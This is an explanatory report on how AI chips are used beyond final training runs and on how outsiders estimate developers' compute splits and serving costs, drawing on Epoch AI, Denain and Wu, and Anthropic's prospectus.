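# What AI Hardware Is Used for Beyond Training: Serving Models, Generating Data and Running Experiments

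## What AI chips do besides the final training run

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fill data centres with them to build and run language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most public discussion of the chips is about the final training run, which produces the version of a model that a company releases. That run takes weeks or months, and the chips are still there when it ends. This section looks at how useful access to them is once the model exists.

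Lenders who take AI chips as collateral, and governments deciding whether to allow their export, need to know what the chips are used for. The final training run is a poor guide. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined three developers and found that final runs made up less than half of each one's R&D compute spending. (Compute is the calculation that chips perform, measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars.) R&D spending excludes the compute used to serve paying customers.

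### Training, inference and how to count them

A language model consists mainly of parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. Text enters the model as tokens, which are often parts of words. The chip turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies it by the weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Running a trained model this way is called inference, whatever the purpose.

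Training begins with the same forward pass. The software then compares the prediction with the actual next token, works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. The weights start as random numbers, and repeating this process over trillions of tokens produces the trained model.

Researchers count this work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them one addition or one multiplication. *CWM* (2025), a paper from Meta on a code-writing model, contains a short derivation. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to produce two sets of results, one for the weights and one for the inputs to each layer. That adds 4. Hence two rules of thumb:

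- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens read or written

People shorten these to "6ND" and "2N per token", where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The word "active" matters because many current models send each token through only part of their weights. A model with 1 trillion parameters may use 100 billion of them for any one token, so the calculation uses 100 billion, though the chips' memory still has to hold all 1 trillion. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave both rules. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, already counted per active parameter because one of the models it compared used only half its weights on a given token. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still treats 2 and 4 FLOP as the usual convention.

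The rules leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. The formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* imply that, in a model of standard proportions, attention takes as much computation as all the weights together once the text has twelve times as many tokens as the model's width (the count of numbers it uses to represent one token). For a width of 8,000, that is 96,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Leaving out attention makes little difference for a short chat, but it may matter for a long session of software work.

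Chips also never run at their rated speed. Nvidia's H100, the industry's usual benchmark chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a workload achieves. The rest is lost while the chip waits for memory or other chips, or sits idle. Renters pay by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), whether or not the chip is busy.

### A fleet and a model to calculate with

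Take 10,000 H100s at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. They cost $480,000 a day, or about $175 million a year, however well or badly the renter uses them. Take also a model with 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active per token, and 20 trillion tokens of training text. To get from FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu divide the FLOP by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, convert the seconds into hours, and multiply by the hourly price. At 35% utilisation:

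```
6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion          = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP
10,000 chips × 989 trillion × 0.35     = 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP per second
1.2 × 10^25 ÷ 3.46 × 10^18             = 3.47 million seconds, about 40 days
10,000 chips × 963 hours × $2          = about $19 million
```

These inputs are uncertain. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for ordinary training, so the example is at the favourable end. However, they chose that range for the H800, a Chinese-market chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links. At 15%, the run takes 94 days and costs $45 million. Their price range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour would change the $19 million estimate to between $14 million and $29 million. The calculation covers only the training on text, so any later reinforcement learning would add to the total.

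If the fleet used the same 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for inference, at 200 billion FLOP per token and still at 35% utilisation, it would process 60 trillion tokens in its 40 days, three times as many as the model saw in training. Utilisation tends to be lower for inference, though. For reinforcement learning, which involves a great deal of inference, Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 10% the fleet would process 17 trillion tokens, and at 1% less than 2 trillion. A FLOP count alone therefore gives a decent estimate of what a training run costs, but a very poor one for most of the work described below.

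### Five other jobs

Serving is inference done to answer requests from users and customers. The developer charges a fee for the answers or provides them free to users it hopes will pay later. Chip-hours spent answering today's requests don't reduce the number needed to answer tomorrow's.

A developer can also use a model to generate synthetic data, which is text for training other models later. The developer gives the model prompts, or existing documents to rewrite. The benefit comes only when someone trains a new model on the data, and it goes to whoever does that training, even if someone else paid for the data.

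Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and a grader scores each attempt. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the attempts rollouts. Generating them is inference, even though the purpose is to improve the model that makes them.

A capability experiment tests an idea for building better models, such as a new mixture of training text. The team trains one or more models, often much smaller than the eventual product, and keeps only the measurements. It can then use what it learned to improve its next large training run. Denain and Wu point out that ideas also spread through publications and rumours, which should let a company behind the frontier skip some of the experiments.

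Finally, developers run AI agents for their own staff. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. An engineer gives it an assignment and gets back finished code or an analysis, so the developer benefits much as it would from extra employees. Outsiders can hardly see this use. Anthropic includes it under research and development, along with training, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

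Of these five uses, only the experiments consist mainly of training. Serving, data generation and agent work are inference, and reinforcement learning mixes the two. The split between training and inference therefore does not match the split between developing models and selling their answers. Writers cause much confusion by using "inference" when they mean serving.

### Why one chip can do all of them, but not equally well

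All of these jobs consist mainly of multiplying numbers by weights, so a chip that can train a model can generally run it as well. An operator can switch a group of chips from one job to another by loading different software and data. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

How well a chip does a job depends on more than its peak speed. When a model writes an answer one token at a time, the chip can spend more time fetching weights from memory than multiplying them, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. In a large training run, thousands of chips continually exchange results, so they need fast links and usually have to be close together. For experiments, Denain and Wu mention waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging, all of which leave chips idle but still costing money.

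Serving has less need to keep its chips in one place, because customers' requests are independent of one another, so small sites are useful. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that the two companies were looking for facilities of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects ran late. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts an installed H100 at about 1.45 kilowatts in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that rate, the example's fleet would draw 14.5 megawatts, less than the capacity of one such site.

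AI chips differ enough that Anthropic spent years on software to exploit the differences. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the software assigns workloads to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's processors.

### Owning, leasing, renting, and buying answers

An owner of chips pays up front, keeps them for their useful life, and bears the loss if better ones make them obsolete. A lessee takes particular equipment for a fixed term. Anthropic has five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom for Google-designed TPUs, at a rent of about $161 billion before interest, and Tom's Hardware notes that it cannot end them except on default. A renter buys capacity from a cloud company, which keeps and maintains the machines. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX this way, and can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial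 period that runs into early 2027.

In practice, the distinction between leasing and renting is blurry. Anthropic's cloud contract with Google, for example, runs to 2033 and requires Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. Epoch AI notes that the industry seldom says "renting" and prefers to speak of buying cloud capacity. Under these arrangements, as with ownership, the holder decides what the chips run and can switch them from serving customers to training from one day to the next. Hardware access means having this control, and the contract determines how long it lasts and who loses money when demand falls.

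A customer who buys a model's answers sends text through an API, a connection that lets one program call another, and pays by the token. The provider picks the chips, holds the weights and can refuse the request. The customer can run an agent this way or save the answers as data, but generally needs access to chips to run a training experiment of its own design.

The same distinction can apply to a model's own developer. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on machines that Epoch AI thinks may amount to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may have no operational control over these machines, in which case it cannot move them to research. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. It does count the machines that run Anthropic's models on other companies' clouds, because Anthropic pays for them. Those machines made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

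### How much compute the leading developers have

Developers use a mixture of chips, so simply counting them would be misleading. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may differ considerably in what they can serve.

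Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. The last column shows each median divided by 16 million, Epoch AI's reference figure for the world's working AI compute at the time.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
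| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

OpenAI's fleet was thus about 174 times the size of the example's. This estimate is among the better supported, since OpenAI disclosed its power capacity (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025) and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta involve much more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, but about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the company does not publish DeepMind's share.

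The world total is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. The working total is 16 million if chips enter use one quarter after sale, and 12 million if they take two quarters. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the working total and that the five developers together probably used less than half. The medians in the table total 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but slightly over half of 12 million, so "less than half" depends on the shorter lag. The rest of the world's chips run smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and systems that have little to do with chatbots, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social networks.

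These figures are ten months old, and the fleets have been growing fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic has since rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. In May, Epoch AI expected the two companies' compute to grow about fourfold over 2026, compared with about threefold for the world as a whole. Together they started the year with 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute, and at those rates they would end it with 20 to 27%.

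## Finding out where a developer's compute goes

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute among jobs, so outsiders estimate it from their spending. Companies must publish their costs before selling shares to the public, and journalists sometimes obtain the accounts of private companies. Denain and Wu compare such figures with estimates of what each released model cost to train. The same method works for any developer whose compute spending is public and whose models are documented well enough to estimate their training costs.

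### The method step by step

1. Find the developer's total compute spending over some period, in a prospectus, an annual report or press coverage.
2. Subtract the cost of serving customers, which accountants usually put under "cost of revenue". The remainder is R&D compute.
3. List the models the developer released and estimate the FLOP of each final run, including post-training. Where the developer published parameters and training tokens, 6ND gives the bulk of it. If it released both a base model and a refined version, count the base model's training once.
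4. Convert the FLOP to dollars through the chip's peak speed, utilisation and the hourly price. The peak has to match the number format. MiniMax-M2 trained on 8-bit numbers, for example, and Denain and Wu use a peak about 1.5 times as high for it.
5. Match the periods. A developer pays for training months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu pair each spending period with the models released one quarter later.
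6. Carry the uncertainty through. Replace each uncertain input with a range, draw a value at random from every range, calculate the result, and repeat. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation. Denain and Wu made 50,000 draws.

Dividing the dollars from step 4 by the dollars from step 2 gives the final runs' share of R&D compute. The 90% interval is the middle 90% of the simulated results.

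In each draw, Denain and Wu apply one utilisation rate and one price to all of a company's models. A company that pays a high rent for one training run probably pays it for the next one too. Drawing separate values for each model would let high and low errors partly cancel, making the interval narrower than the evidence justifies.

The example from the previous section shows how wide the range of estimates can be. An outsider may know that the model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train but not know the rent or the utilisation. Using Denain and Wu's ranges for both, which run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the training run has a median cost of $31 million and a 90% interval of about $15 million to $63 million. Suppose that the developer rents its 10,000 chips all year for $175 million and reports $75 million of that as the cost of serving. That leaves $100 million for R&D compute. The final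 run's share of it would be 31% at the median, with a 90% interval of about 15% to 63%, so the outsider could not be sure that the final run took less than half.

### Final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI made the first of these estimates, for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Reports in The Information and The New York Times put that spending at $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. They also reported $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which means that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on all R&D compute, including training. If the cost was spread over three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion. The figures come from investor documents of September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

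Final runs cost roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute, most of which probably went to GPT-4.5. For that model, Epoch AI skipped step 3 and priced the machines directly, because it had better evidence about them than about the model's FLOP. Some of that evidence came from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. These ranges give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a geometric midpoint of about $390 million.

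The other models are smaller, but their training compute is no better known. For Sora Turbo, a video generator, Epoch AI estimates 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and the upper figure would cost about $260 million at the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and price. If both GPT-4.5 and Sora Turbo were at the top of their ranges, final runs would have taken only about 30% of OpenAI's R&D compute, so the conclusion that they took a minority is solid even though the exact figure of 10% is uncertain.

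Denain and Wu took two more cases from the prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside compute suppliers, but the company also owns and leases some hardware. If its R&D teams used much of that hardware, the true total would be higher and the share for final runs lower.

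MiniMax's higher figure depends largely on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu had to guess how much compute it took, and their median estimate of its cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider a large figure reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without those models, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because they removed the video models' final runs but could not remove the experiments behind them. If video's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, the figure for the remaining models would be about 18%.

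That interval runs from about half the median to twice the median. Price and utilisation alone produced nearly the same spread in the example above, so better FLOP estimates would hardly narrow it. Applying that spread to the headline figures gives roughly 11 to 45% for MiniMax, including its video models, and 6 to 25% for Z.ai. MiniMax's interval must be wider, given how little anyone knows about Hailuo 02, and could extend above 50%.

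The dates are also inconsistent. Denain and Wu treat the $141 million as MiniMax's spending in the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's separate breakdown of AI companies' costs lists $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more on R&D compute over a full year than Denain and Wu assumed, and the final runs' share was lower.

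Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the frontier to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs, because they can skip some experiments or train on a competitor's outputs. MiniMax fits that prediction, though much less clearly when its video models are excluded. Z.ai also trails the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu say that three cases with wide error bars do not provide strong evidence either way.

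### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, makes the first two steps much more reliable than OpenAI's leaked figures do. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that, of the rest, at most $640 million went to free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

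| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access, at most | $119 million (5%) | $640 million (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The last two rows depend on each other, since any dollar not spent on free access belongs in the bottom row. If free access had cost nothing, training, research and internal use would have taken $6.57 billion in 2026, or 73% of the total. Their share for 2026 is therefore between 66 and 73%, compared with 51 to 56% a year earlier.

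Compute for serving grew 2.3-fold between the two periods and compute for the R&D group about fivefold, even though revenue rose 14-fold. Anthropic says that demand exceeded the compute it had, so serving's smaller share reflects how the company rationed its chips rather than a drop in what customers wanted. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

The Information had earlier reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in the whole of 2025 and kept 40% of its revenue after paying for serving. Epoch AI calculated that the other 60% of revenue, which totaled about $4.5 billion, put serving costs at $2.7 billion. Serving therefore made up 40% of combined spending on training and serving, which fits between the filing's 44% for early 2025 and 27% for early 2026.

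Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*), more than in the whole first half. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives $18.81 billion for the first nine months, over half of the company's operating expenses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. None of these totals separates serving from R&D.

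They also don't show how much larger the fleet became. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. Part of the increase therefore went to higher prices for the same kind of chips. Rijo also notes that the interim statements are unaudited. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, still carries a warning that the information is incomplete and may change.

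### OpenAI after 2024

The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. Working from press reports, Epoch AI concludes that the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. It also puts OpenAI's 2025 cloud spending at $16.3 billion, or about $8 billion for each half. Spending on inference would then have more than quadrupled in a year, while spending on R&D grew by about 60%. By contrast, R&D's share of compute grew at Anthropic.

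OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have also leaked. They became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and were then verified by the Financial Times, so *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats them as reported rather than filed. They show costs of $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. The roughly $17 billion paid to Microsoft is near the reported cloud bill, but the two figures shouldn't be treated as the same because OpenAI had also begun renting from other suppliers. Payments to one supplier also don't show which jobs the chips ran. The public figure for 2026 is a planned budget of about $50 billion, which isn't broken down by use.

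The next table lists the splits. "Serving" here means what each source reports as inference or cost of revenue, and the share is serving divided by the total.

| Developer and period | Serving | Other compute | Serving share | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | 26% | Press reports, Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | Press reports, Epoch AI |
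| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% | Press reports, Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion | $6.57 billion | 27% | Prospectus, Tom's Hardware |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 21% | Prospectus, Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 5% | Prospectus, Epoch AI |

### How these figures go wrong

Accountants sort costs by business purpose rather than by what the chips are doing. Answering a free user takes the same kind of computation as answering a paying one, but Anthropic appears to count free use under sales and marketing, as a cost of attracting customers. An analyst who counted only cost of revenue could therefore miss up to a fifth of the compute used to answer outside users in early 2026. The size of that gap is uncertain. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of free use in early 2025 at no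 more than $119 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives almost the same figure, $120 million, for all sales, marketing and partnership costs in that period. Free access can hardly have used up the whole budget, so its real cost was probably well below $119 million.

Internal use creates the opposite problem. Anthropic counts it as R&D, so the $5.93 billion overstates what the company spent on building models. The published figures don't show how much of that total was internal use.

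Another mistake is to read shares of dollars as shares of computation. Chips are busier during final runs than during experiments, so each dollar spent on final runs buys more FLOP. If final runs take 10% of R&D spending at 30% utilisation, and everything else runs at 10% utilisation, final runs account for 25% of the FLOP. The difference matters when a government sets a threshold in FLOP and an analyst tries to use a company's accounts to check whether the company has crossed it.

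Comparing companies by their spending can also be misleading. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, yet an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of the year at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which may cost less to rent than Nvidia's. The two figures may also cover different things, and the memo is a competitor's estimate.

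Cloud partners also make the comparison harder. Anthropic pays for the machines that run Claude on its partners' clouds, books all the revenue and gives the partners a share. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the machines that ran OpenAI's models on its cloud, and OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue. So the same kind of serving counts as Anthropic's compute but not as OpenAI's. If Microsoft's machines came to the full 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, including them would raise the serving share for OpenAI's models in 2025 from 50% to 60%.

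The accounts are least informative about R&D itself. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes "training" from "research" compute, which is why Epoch AI added the two together. Subtracting final runs leaves a mixture of experiments, data generation and unreleased models, and the developers discussed here don't publish a breakdown. The boundary between the final run and other R&D is also somewhat arbitrary. Under Denain and Wu's definition, the rollouts a model generates during its own reinforcement learning belong to its final run, but synthetic text that another model wrote for it beforehand does not. A developer that moved work from one to the other would appear to change its priorities even if it used its chips in the same way.

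The one-quarter lag in step 5 is only a rule of thumb, and it matters most for a company that is growing fast. OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, so if an analyst assigns a large run to the wrong year, the denominator can be off by more than a factor of two.

### Does inference take most AI compute?

The figures above do not support the common claim that inference has overtaken training as the main use of AI chips, at least as a general rule for serving at individual developers. Even with free use included, serving took at most 34% of Anthropic's compute in early 2026, and the shares at MiniMax and Z.ai were lower. OpenAI is the only possible exception. In 2025, serving took about half of the compute on its own machines, and perhaps somewhat more than half with Microsoft's included.

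The claim is more plausible if "inference" also covers data generation, agents for staff and reinforcement learning rollouts, which are all counted in the R&D figures. At Anthropic, these uses would have to make up at least a quarter of the $5.93 billion in R&D spending for inference to exceed half of all compute in early 2026, if free use was at its ceiling. If free use cost nothing, they would have to make up about a third of $6.57 billion. Either share seems likely for a company that uses its own model heavily, but Anthropic has published nothing that would confirm it.

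The industry-wide split may differ from that of the largest developers, because the five largest used only about 38% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, by the estimates in the previous section. If they used 40% of their share for serving, that would be about 15% of the world's AI compute. Serving would then exceed half of the world total only if everyone else used more than about 56% of their compute for it.

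That could well be true. Companies can serve users with a freely downloadable model they didn't train, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements have to run whenever somebody opens a feed. Epoch AI cites third-party estimates that Meta split its AI compute about equally between such systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. But companies also train these systems, and Epoch AI does not fully break down the remainder or divide it into training and inference. None of the figures cited here, including Anthropic's 27% and OpenAI's 50%, measures inference's share across the industry.

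## Working out what it costs to serve a model

You can't tell how many answers a developer served from its spending alone. The same 16 chips can generate a million tokens for less than $1 or for $17, depending mostly on how many people use them at once. This difference comes from how a chip handles a single request.

### Prefill and decode

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. In the first phase, prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. They fetch each weight from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next. In the second phase, decode, the model writes the answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chips run through the model 1,000 times, fetching the weights again for each token.

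A chip can calculate while it fetches data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) therefore treats the duration of each phase as the longer of two times:

```
time = max(FLOP ÷ arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)
```

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data travels from the chip's memory to its arithmetic units. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB per second of bandwidth, so 16 of them together have 1.28 TB of memory and 53.6 TB per second of bandwidth. The example's model has 1 trillion weights, which take up 1 TB if the operator stores each in 8 bits (one byte).

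Processing the prompt takes 8,000 × 200 billion FLOP, or 51 milliseconds at the chips' peak 8-bit speed, which is twice their 16-bit speed. Reading all the weights once takes 19 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. In decode, the 200 billion FLOP for one token take 0.006 milliseconds, but reading the 0.1 TB of active weights takes 1.9 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

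On these chips, the limit shifts from bandwidth to arithmetic at about 3,000 tokens processed together. A short prompt processed alone can therefore be limited by bandwidth too. Decode would become limited by arithmetic if 3,000 people were waiting for their next token at once, but memory usually runs out first.

### What the KV cache holds

In each layer, the attention step produces two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine whether the token is relevant to later ones, and the value is the information they take from it if it is. Neither list changes once calculated, so the software keeps both in the chips' memory, in what is called the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token.

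```
cache per token = numbers stored per layer × layers × bytes per number
```

For Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model with 1 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Epoch AI calculates that the keys and values for 8,000 tokens take up 280 MB, or 35 KB per token. This is small because Kimi stores them in compressed form, which requires several times as much attention arithmetic during decode. From here on, the example's model also uses 35 KB per token.

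All users share one copy of the weights, but each needs their own cache. After the weights are loaded, the 16 chips have 280 GB left, enough for 8 million tokens of context. That could be 1,000 users with 8,000 tokens each, or 62 users with 128,000. If the cache took ten times as much memory per token, the same space would hold 100 users or 6. The serving software also needs some memory, so the real limits are lower.

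### The cost per million tokens

At $2 per chip-hour, 16 chips cost $32 an hour. Leaving the cache aside for the moment, the calculation for output tokens is short:

```
One user
0.1 TB ÷ 53.6 TB/s            = 1.9 ms per token, about 536 tokens per second
$32 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 536 × 1,000,000 = about $17 per million tokens

256 users
1 TB ÷ 53.6 TB/s                 = 19 ms per step, in which each user gets one token
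256 ÷ 0.0187 s                   = about 13,700 tokens per second
$32 ÷ 3,600 ÷ 13,700 × 1,000,000 = about $0.65 per million tokens
```

A step with 256 users takes ten times as long as a step with one, because different tokens use different parts of the model. If each token used a random tenth of the weights, the chance that none of *n* users needed a particular weight would be 0.9 to the power *n*. Ten users would therefore need 65% of the weights between them, and 32 users would need 97%. The first few extra users lower the cost per user only a little, since each adds nearly as much reading as the first. Once the chips are reading almost all the weights, additional users add very little to the total cost.

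The next table adds the cache, which the chips also have to read at every step.

| Simultaneous users | Context per user (tokens) | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,000 | 535 | $17 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 94 | $12 |
| 32 | 8,000 | 55 | $5.10 |
| 256 | 8,000 | 50 | $0.69 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 42 | $0.21 |
| 62 | 128,000 | 42 | $3.40 |
| 30 | 262,000 | 43 | $6.80 |

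In the last three rows the memory is full, so a step takes about 24 milliseconds whatever the context length, because an H100 needs that long to read all 80 GB. The cost per token then depends only on how many users fit. With 262,000 tokens of context, a fairly ordinary length for a long coding session, 30 users fit, and the cost per token is ten times what the simple calculation for 256 users gave.

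Input tokens cost less than output tokens. Prefill, the processing of the prompt, costs $0.056 per million tokens at peak speed, excluding the arithmetic for attention. With 256 users, a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost roughly a tenth of a cent, about 40% of it for prefill.

These are minimum costs, and real ones are several times higher. Chips don't reach their rated speeds, and they have to exchange results at every layer. Here the exchange is between two servers, because H100 servers normally hold eight chips. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips and found that the formulas overestimated speed fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. The formulas fit the measurements best with chips at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.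 The 30% includes time lost to communication between chips.

With those corrections, a step for 256 users takes 72 milliseconds instead of 20. Each user gets 14 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost about $2.50. These figures are only a rough guide, because Epoch AI fitted the corrections to a different model and a mixture of chips. Unused capacity raises the cost further. With only 128 users, each step is barely shorter, so a million tokens cost nearly $5. A service with steady traffic therefore has a cost advantage over one whose users all log on at the same time of day.

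Long contexts reduce output more in Epoch AI's calculation than in the table. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if every request had 8,000 input tokens. The total falls to 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens and to 500 million with 128,000. This decline is 40-fold, compared with 16-fold in the table, because Epoch AI also counts the work of reading each prompt from scratch, and attention makes that work grow faster than the prompt's length.

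### Ways to cut the cost

Batching, or handling many requests together, lowers the cost more than anything else in the example, from $17 to under $1. It does this by spreading each read of the weights over more users. It can't spread reads of the caches, because each cache belongs to one user. Batching also slows each user's output, from a possible 535 tokens a second to 50. Early systems waited for a whole batch to finish before starting another. With continuous batching, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines it, a new request joins as soon as an old one ends.

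Storing the weights in fewer bits reduces the amount of data the chips have to read. With 4-bit weights, the example's model takes up 0.5 TB, and the cost at 256 users falls from $0.69 to $0.37. The space left for caches grows from 280 GB to 780 GB, which matters even more when contexts are long. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it has to expand the weights before using them, and prefill gets no faster. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB300, calculate in 4 bits directly. Coarser numbers can make answers worse, and operators have to test how much because the effect depends on the model.

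Sparse models such as the example's save less in serving than their active parameter count suggests. A dense model of 1 trillion parameters, one that uses all its weights for every token, would need ten times as much arithmetic in prefill. At 256 users, though, it would decode at about the same cost, because the chips read every weight either way. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would do the same arithmetic as the example's model and decode for about $0.11. The extra 900 billion parameters presumably make the model better, but the operator has to find the memory to hold them and enough users to share the reading. (Developers can also train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run.)

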